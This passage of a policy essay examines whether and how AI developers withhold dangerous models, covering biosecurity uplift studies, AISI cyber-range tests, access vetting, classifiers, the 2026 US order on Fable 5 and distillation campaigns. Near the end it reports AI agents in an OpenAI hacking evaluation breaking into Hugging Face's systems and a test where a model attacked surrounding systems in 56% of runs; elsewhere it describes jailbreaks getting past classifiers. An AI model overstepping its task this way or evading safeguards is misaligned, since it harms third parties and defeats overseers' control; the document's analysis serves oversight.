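The models often did better still alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. On difficult questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, leading human experts averaged 22% and novices with models averaged 28%, according to Hindustan Times. The newest models scored between 55% and 61% without a human. METR (2026), an article by one of the trial's authors, adds that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on such questions within their own specialities. The participants in the laboratory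 trial had access to o3 and still got little measurable benefit from it.

A high score therefore does not show that a beginner can do the work. It is more informative about people who already have the manual skills, because they can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out a good suggestion. There is less evidence about these users, and much of it concerns legitimate research. In a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a common laboratory method over several rounds of experiments, and reported that one new mechanism made the method 79 times as efficient. OpenAI was testing its own model on a simple system, and professionals ran the experiments. The result suggests that a model can improve work that skilled people already know how to do, but it doesn't show how much a skilled group with bad intentions would gain.

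The two kinds of attacker also call for different defences. RAND (2026) argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with little expertise. A well-funded group can get round such barriers, so higher costs and a greater chance of being caught are more likely to deter it. Withholding weights mostly works by cutting off access, so it would be most effective against people who need a model's help and can't get it elsewhere.

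### When developers test their own models

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI examined how much danger their release could add. An attacker would remove the model's refusals, which ordinary tests leave in place. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on biological tasks related to creating threats, with web access, and separately on hacking exercises.

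The altered version of gpt-oss-120b still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below "High", the level at which it considers a dangerous ability a serious concern. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so the altered model might only slightly increase what people could do in biology with open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

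This kind of test suits a decision about weights because it accounts for what an attacker could do after downloading them. But it is only moderately reassuring that the model was weaker than o3, given how well o3 did against virologists. OpenAI also chose the tests, set the threshold and wanted to release the model.

The baseline for comparison also rises with every release. Suppose each new open-weight model adds 10% to some dangerous ability compared with the best one already available. Each developer could truthfully say its own release made little difference, yet after five releases the ability would have grown by 61%. Developers should therefore compare a new model both with the latest competitor and with what was available before open-weight models could help at all.

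Developers have been less confident about their most capable models. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after biosecurity experts said chatbots had given them detailed and dangerous answers, the same companies said that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is about what the companies can rule out and the second is about particular answers, but outsiders would find it hard to tell from them how dangerous a model was.

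Independent testing helps, but tests vary in how independent they are. The laboratory trial's main measure was registered in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result later. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board and gave input on parts of the design, but had no authority over it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. This should make good trials easier to fund, but much of the money will come from companies whose models the lab may have to judge.

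Public bodies can also sound more certain than the evidence allows. The British government's announcement of AISI's 2025 report said that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. Two months later, Hong and colleagues published a much less clear result. Both could be right if models help with some procedures and not others, as the results for growing cells roughly suggest.

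### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Computer attacks don't require manual skill, so a model can do more of the work itself. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

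AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 tests of a model that Anthropic had withheld from the general public. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, which simulates an industrial control system.

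AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by May a later version of the same model had completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could partly be luck, but luck is less likely to explain why the later version completed a range that the earlier one had failed. A test result may therefore need updating within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

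These ranges were easier to attack than a well-protected network. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. Nobody was defending the network, and it had little defensive software. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, staff who noticed an intruder could disconnect a machine or close a stolen account, and the attacker might have to start again. A model that succeeds by trying everything, regardless of the alarms it sets off, could therefore do well on the range and badly against active defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

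Our hospital is probably more like the range than like the well-defended company. A test without defenders is weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the model's time as just over five hours.

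This range had automatic protection on its machines, but still no human or AI defenders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual security features, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI nevertheless called its results a minimum estimate, because more money, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

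None of these tests measured marginal risk directly. AISI did not compare human attackers who had a model with others who did not, so its results show what a model can do but not how much it adds. A state's hackers could probably break into a weakly defended network already, so a model would mainly save the state time and wages. A criminal without that skill might gain an entirely new ability. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but these don't settle the question yet, because "AI-assisted" could mean anything from writing an email to carrying out nearly the whole attack.

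Defenders also gain, as Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2024. Over two weeks, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its research platform for flaws. It repaired several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, which would be hard for a hospital like ours.

### Whether it is all online already

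A common objection to withholding models is that they only repeat what anyone can find on the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this objection in 2024, in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*. They pointed out that an alarming study of AI and bioweapons had relied on information also available on sites such as Wikipedia. In a later experiment by RAND, people with models did no better at planning a biological attack than people with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle to such attacks.

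This was a fair reading of the evidence about the models of that time. The objection still holds whenever a simple search would give the same answer, or when the attacker mainly lacks something a model can't supply, such as equipment. But even when facts are public, there can be few people able to use them, and a model may help someone find the relevant facts, combine them for a particular purpose, or act on them.

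A search engine works best for people who know what to search for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". This resembles Bostrom's attention hazard. But an expert's alarm is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, and other experts told reporters that an attack would still take considerable expertise.

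Models can add danger by helping people combine facts that are already online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups had the internet, but the group that also had models was about four times as accurate. If having the facts online were enough, the gap should have been small. In the laboratory trial, participants could look up the general principles for choosing materials but not which of the items in front of them to use, and many who had both the internet and a model chose wrong. A model that gets this choice right provides help that the internet did not.

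The objection that the information is already public is weakest when the model does the work itself. AISI had not planted a route into Zero Energy, so the models could not have looked one up. They made guesses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those guesses and built their own tools. Plenty of public writing on computer security must have helped them, as it helps human experts, but an attacker still gains from hiring an expert who learned from public sources.

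A fair test of the objection is whether similar people, with the same time and motivation but only the internet, would get the same result. Novices in a laboratory would get nearly the same result without mid-2025 models, though the margin of uncertainty is wide. People working on biology problems on a computer would not. For attacks on networks, nobody has published the comparison with Zero Energy, but few people without training could do what the two Astra models did, even with the internet. If the criminals who want to get into our hospital's appointment system had such a model without its safeguards, they would no longer need to understand the relevant research. They would need to state a goal and, if the hospital's network were about as hard to enter as AISI's range, pay a few hundred dollars for computing.

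## How developers restrict access, and the cases of 2026

A criminal who wants to break into our hospital's appointment system can't simply rent an Astra model with its safeguards switched off. The developer decides who may have an account, checks some customers' identity and purpose, trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, reviews suspicious activity, and can withdraw access. But a security consultant hired by the hospital to find flaws in the system before criminals do might send the same request. The safeguards should stop the criminal and help the consultant, but they often can't distinguish between the two.

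### Accounts, identity and purpose

Developers sell most of their models to almost anyone. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, available everywhere on the day it was released in June 2026, but it chose which customers could use a version with fewer safeguards. A short customer list keeps out nearly all criminals, along with nearly all consultants.

A provider that chooses its customers may still not know who is using its model, because customers build it into their own systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lists internal tools, automated agents and customer-facing products that may pass requests to a model. The provider sees the company's account, even if the person typing is a contractor in another country.

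Verification programmes admit more people than a list of chosen partners. Applicants show who they are and what work they do, and those who qualify get a less restricted model. OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations this way, with several levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions of GPT-5.6 responded to requests for advanced security work, such as developing a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). The public version, Sol, responded to 1.5% of them, the version for defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the least restricted, to 95%. Our consultant would need GPT-5.6-Cyber, since breaking into a system with permission involves much the same steps as breaking in without it.

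A developer can also match access to the user's work. Anthropic planned a biology programme that would remove Fable 5's safeguards on biology and chemistry but leave its cybersecurity safeguards in place. That seems sensible, because someone designing a gene therapy does not need help with hacking.

Legitimate users have to complete paperwork and wait, and people without a recognised employer may find it hard to qualify at all. The provider learns who applicants are and what they say they intend to do, but it can't confirm what they will do with an answer. It may not know basic facts about its ordinary customers either. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals in June, the company had no reliable way to check nationality as people used its models, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

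### Refusals and filters

Once a request reaches the model, the model's training may lead it to refuse. Users sometimes try to get past a model's safeguards with unusual prompts, which developers call jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about a fifth as many as Sol did. This is a large improvement, although OpenAI chose the jailbreaks, and criminals may find others.

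The model's response depends mainly on what the user writes, which can't establish whether the hospital really hired our consultant. OpenAI partly addresses this by applying stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so that the model refuses a wider range of their requests. This makes sense if OpenAI rates accounts accurately, but a legitimate researcher whose account looks risky gets a less useful model.

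Developers back up the model's refusals with filters called classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. When one detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. OpenAI checks GPT-5.6's output while the model is still writing. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explains that in riskier cases the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, then withhold the answer if it breaks the rules. Legitimate users sometimes have to wait for this review.

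Classifiers make mistakes, and a developer can partly choose which kind. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because of the margin, a user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material.

Anthropic's early data showed the safeguards triggering in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but those interruptions could be concentrated among a few users. If a hundred people each have one session, and five of them work in security or biology, the filters could interrupt four of those five and still trigger in only 4% of sessions. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Much of our consultant's work would go to that older model, while the hospital's accountant might never notice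 a filter.

Before release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's classifiers for a reward. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of dangerous requests, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely, which requires monitoring.

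### Logs, reviews and withdrawal

One conversation may not show what a user is doing. A question about a flaw in hospital software could come from a student, our consultant or a criminal, but a month of questions might show which. When a GPT-5.6 conversation triggers an alarm, OpenAI can review the account's other relevant conversations. OpenAI says this helps it distinguish persistent misuse from security work that uses the same technical ideas.

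Anthropic went further with Fable 5 and similarly capable models by keeping all traffic for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train models on this data, to record every time an employee looks at it, and then to delete it in almost all cases. Businesses that send confidential material may still dislike the arrangement, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that the policy causes the company real difficulty with its customers. OpenAI says it is working with businesses on ways to detect misuse while revealing less of their data, and on safety controls that customers can run themselves.

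Logs record what people ask a model and how it answers, but not what people do afterwards. If a criminal used an answer against our hospital, the provider might never hear about the attack or connect it to the criminal's account. A review can also finish too late to prevent the harm.

The provider can then close the account or withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling two models for all its customers. A developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights. Disabling the models also cut off every legitimate user, and Greenberg Traurig warned companies that had built Fable 5 into their systems to expect interruptions. Withdrawing a model does not affect answers that users already have.

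### Mythos Preview goes to selected partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme to use the model for defence instead. Anthropic shared the model with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

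Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to start fixing flaws first. It also said its safeguards were not yet good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model before using them on one like Mythos.

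Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners would later pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. They were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic used delay much more deliberately than OpenAI had in 2019. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It reported three examples to the software's maintainers and described them publicly after they were fixed. For many flaws that were still open, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that can later prove what Anthropic had found without revealing it before then. Attackers could still learn from the announcement that models were good at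 finding flaws.

By June other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new members worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and that Anthropic declined to name them. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single hospital would affect far fewer. A hospital would benefit when partners fixed flaws in the operating systems and browsers it uses, but it might not be helped if the flaw was in an appointment system from a small supplier.

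### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with all its safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the partners who already had Mythos Preview.

In April the public could not use Anthropic's best model at all. From June they could use a model that performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions that triggered no filter. This is good evidence for premise 3, that an API keeps most of a model's benefit, at least for people outside security and biology.

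But Anthropic now relied on filters to restrict access to dangerous abilities, where it had previously relied on a list of partners. Defeating the safeguards on an older public model would have given someone only that model's abilities, but defeating Fable 5's might give them some that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public two months earlier. After three days, a dispute about this took both models offline.

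### The US order of 12 June

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

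Anthropic complied but objected. It said Commerce's letter had given no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to produce some software flaws and code that exploited one of them. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that Amazon had shared its findings with the administration, and that the White House then worried about China's access. RANE says the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic says it affected Fable 5. Because the two share an underlying model, both accounts may describe the same jailbreak.

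Whether the order was justified depends on how much risk the jailbreak added. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, this particular jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and a government may reasonably worry that one gap in the filters means there are others. Commerce did not publish a detailed case, so outsiders can't properly compare the two sides' arguments.

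Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating with the government and training another classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which suggests that Anthropic had not been obviously careless with the first set.

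Commerce removed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which suggests that officials trusted a list of approved users more than they trusted filters. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

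Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A rating like this might have prevented some of the argument in June by requiring both sides to say how much ability they thought the jailbreak added.

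### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it much less clear that the letters can cover the use of a model through an API.

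The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia, but its restrictions applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

American export rules can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, this may legally count as an export to that person's home country. It is unclear whether giving someone access to Fable 5 counts as a release, because users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as release.

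The government's best reply is probably that selling access might eventually give away some of the technology through distillation. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on foreign nationals still do not cover that version. If the possibility of slow, difficult extraction does not make sharing software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make selling access to a model one.

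This is a legal version of Shevlane's point that a model is both information and a tool. Commerce's order treated foreigners who used the tool as though Anthropic had given them the technology behind it. According to the essay, access probably does count as release for staff who work directly with the weights.

The process was also unusual. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. A company had sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The withdrawal gave Anthropic immediate relief but did not settle whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

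Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied that standard to every developer.

### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a system that would let companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it offered the three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

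Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, which wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release, and that 20 partners would get access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It may have been legally voluntary, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

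OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was its best model yet for cybersecurity but did not reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of dangerous abilities. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some parts of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI opposed making government approval of customers the long-term default because it would keep the best tools from users and defenders who needed them. It accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a general release.

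Quartz (2026) reports that the general release came on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The public therefore waited 13 days. That is enough time to find some faults in new safeguards, but very little for hospitals and other defenders to repair their systems.

### GPT-6 Astra and the widening of vetted access

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given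 only a general goal.

OpenAI nevertheless began releasing Astra on 3 September because it believed its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, AFP reported. It initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and said it would later extend access through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

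OpenAI warned ordinary users that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, even some with no obvious connection to security. It was also building a business on the abilities it was restricting, and Fortune reports that it saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest both in offering Astra widely and in having special access to sell, though this doesn't make its safety reasons false.

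Anthropic continued to release models in pairs. On 1 September it made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Claude Security, its product for business customers, had already begun using Mythos 5 to scan their code for flaws, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes. This lets more customers use Mythos 5 to find flaws they need to repair, without letting them ask the model for anything else.

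On 6 October Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Security professionals can apply for the level that fits their work, and members of Project Glasswing move to the level called Specialized Access. Six months after Anthropic chose its first partners for Mythos Preview, our consultant could apply to use a newer model herself, although Anthropic still decides whether she qualifies.

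The table compares the restrictions, counting the US order separately from Anthropic's own decisions.

| Case | What was withheld | From whom | Stated reason | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The whole model | Everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | It could find and exploit software flaws, and safeguards were not ready | Anthropic | From 7 April, with no general release; the public got Fable 5 after nine weeks |
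| Mythos 5 | The version without cybersecurity safeguards | Everyone except Glasswing partners | The same abilities would help attackers | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | From 9 June; applications for its successor, Mythos 5.1, widened on 6 October |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both models | Foreign nationals under the order, and all customers in practice | National security, after a reported jailbreak | The Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the suspension to everyone | 14 days for some US users of Mythos 5; 19 days for Fable 5 |
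| GPT-5.6 | All three models | Everyone except about 20 partners | The government wanted to test security first | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its most advanced cybersecurity abilities | Everyone except a small group of testers | OpenAI rated it Critical | OpenAI | From its launch in September, with no end date announced |

Developers gradually withheld less. In April, Anthropic kept a whole model from the public, while in September OpenAI withheld only certain uses of Astra. The second approach is much better for people with ordinary uses, but it relies more on filters and vetting. OpenAI also considered Astra dangerous enough for its highest risk category and still sold a restricted version to the public. Of the five restrictions, only the US order was legally compulsory, and only that order took away access people already had.

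### Harm while the developer runs the model

All these restrictions apply to customers. They do nothing to stop harm from a model that its own developer is running.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Agents working on these exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models.

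No outsider had misused an account. Reviewing customers' conversations would not have revealed the attack either, because it came from the company's own tests.

Based on tests it ran after the incident, OpenAI said the safeguards on its public service would have prevented it. The agents were evidently working without all of those safeguards. It makes sense to test this way because filters can hide how dangerous a model is, and AISI also switches them off in its tests. But it means a developer may run its model in a more dangerous form than any customer can use.

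OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and its isolation of models. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test with decoys, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, tried this in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after a known failure, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

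As a result, Astra's release also included automatic monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop it if it seems to be doing something its user did not authorise. Unlike a filter for criminal requests, these monitors are useful even if every customer is honest. A legitimate user's long task may pause for approval or, when it runs through the API, stop altogether.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't support the case for publishing weights. If 100 companies could run the same agents without safeguards, any of them could make the same mistake, and some would have weaker isolation than OpenAI. But keeping a model from the public isn't enough to make it safe. The attack is closer to Bostrom's artificial intelligence hazard than to the misuse OpenAI feared with GPT-2 and GPT-3. To prevent another one, a developer has to control its own use of the model as well as its customers'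 use.

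## How long withholding delays the spread of a capability

A developer that controls how it and its customers use a model still can't control what other companies build. The premise that nobody else will soon release an equally capable model therefore usually holds only for a while. A capability can reach new people by five main routes.

| Route | What the newcomer gets | Whether the original developer can stop it |
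|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Their own model with a similar ability | No |
| Published methods | A recipe, which still takes data, chips and skilled staff to follow | Only before publication |
| Distillation | Their own model with some of the original's abilities and none of its filters | Only by refusing further answers |
| Theft of weights | The original model | Only before the theft |
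| Resold or shared access | Use of the original model, with its filters still on | Yes, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model |

### Building the same ability elsewhere

Leading companies can match one another quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the two models did equally well in their first attempts at AISI's simulated company network. But GPT-5.5 stayed behind an API, so its release did not let anyone remove its safeguards.

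For a withheld capability to become openly available, someone has to publish the weights of a comparable model. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which have far less computing power than their American competitors. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that found the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Just Security also reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023.

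Published methods make catching up easier, as they did for the students who copied GPT-2. Leading developers now publish less, but Bostrom points out that a firm can also learn by hiring a rival's employees or taking apart its product. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of these contributed to a new model, because the company that benefits has little reason to explain.

### Training on another model's answers

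Distillation is a normal way for a company to make a cheaper version of its own model. A rival can use the same technique by sending that model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The questions focused on reasoning, programming and using software tools.

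Anthropic later told US lawmakers about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Lawfare reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would be normal for a working programmer. A limit on each customer's questions, one of the controls Shevlane suggested, does little against someone with 25,000 accounts.

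The US government made broader accusations in September. In their warning *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese developers and describe distillation as the core of their strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3, though Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates still don't fit.

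Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the copying helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports this only as a possibility. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

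Distillation also seems to copy some abilities better than others. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which had been available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Yet British and American testing institutes found that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the latest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that Fable 5's filters sent most hacking questions to an older model, so anyone copying its answers would have collected many good examples of programming but few of hacking. If so, filters slow the spread of a dangerous ability as well as its direct misuse.

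A copied model doesn't come with those filters, and its new owner may not add any. According to The Decoder, the two institutes found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Offering a model widely through an API gives rivals more answers to copy than sharing it with fifty partners does. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the data less useful to them. This might work, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

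### Resold accounts and stolen weights

Resellers also sell access through the same fraudulent accounts. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced any that the company banned, and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI complained of unauthorised resellers in a letter to Congress in February.

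A criminal who wants to attack our hospital could therefore use a model without giving its provider a real name. But the model's refusals and filters would still apply, and the provider could still withdraw the model from everyone. Resale weakens identity checks and makes it harder to notice a pattern in one person's requests. Resale would be much more dangerous if a vetted customer sold access to a version with few safeguards.

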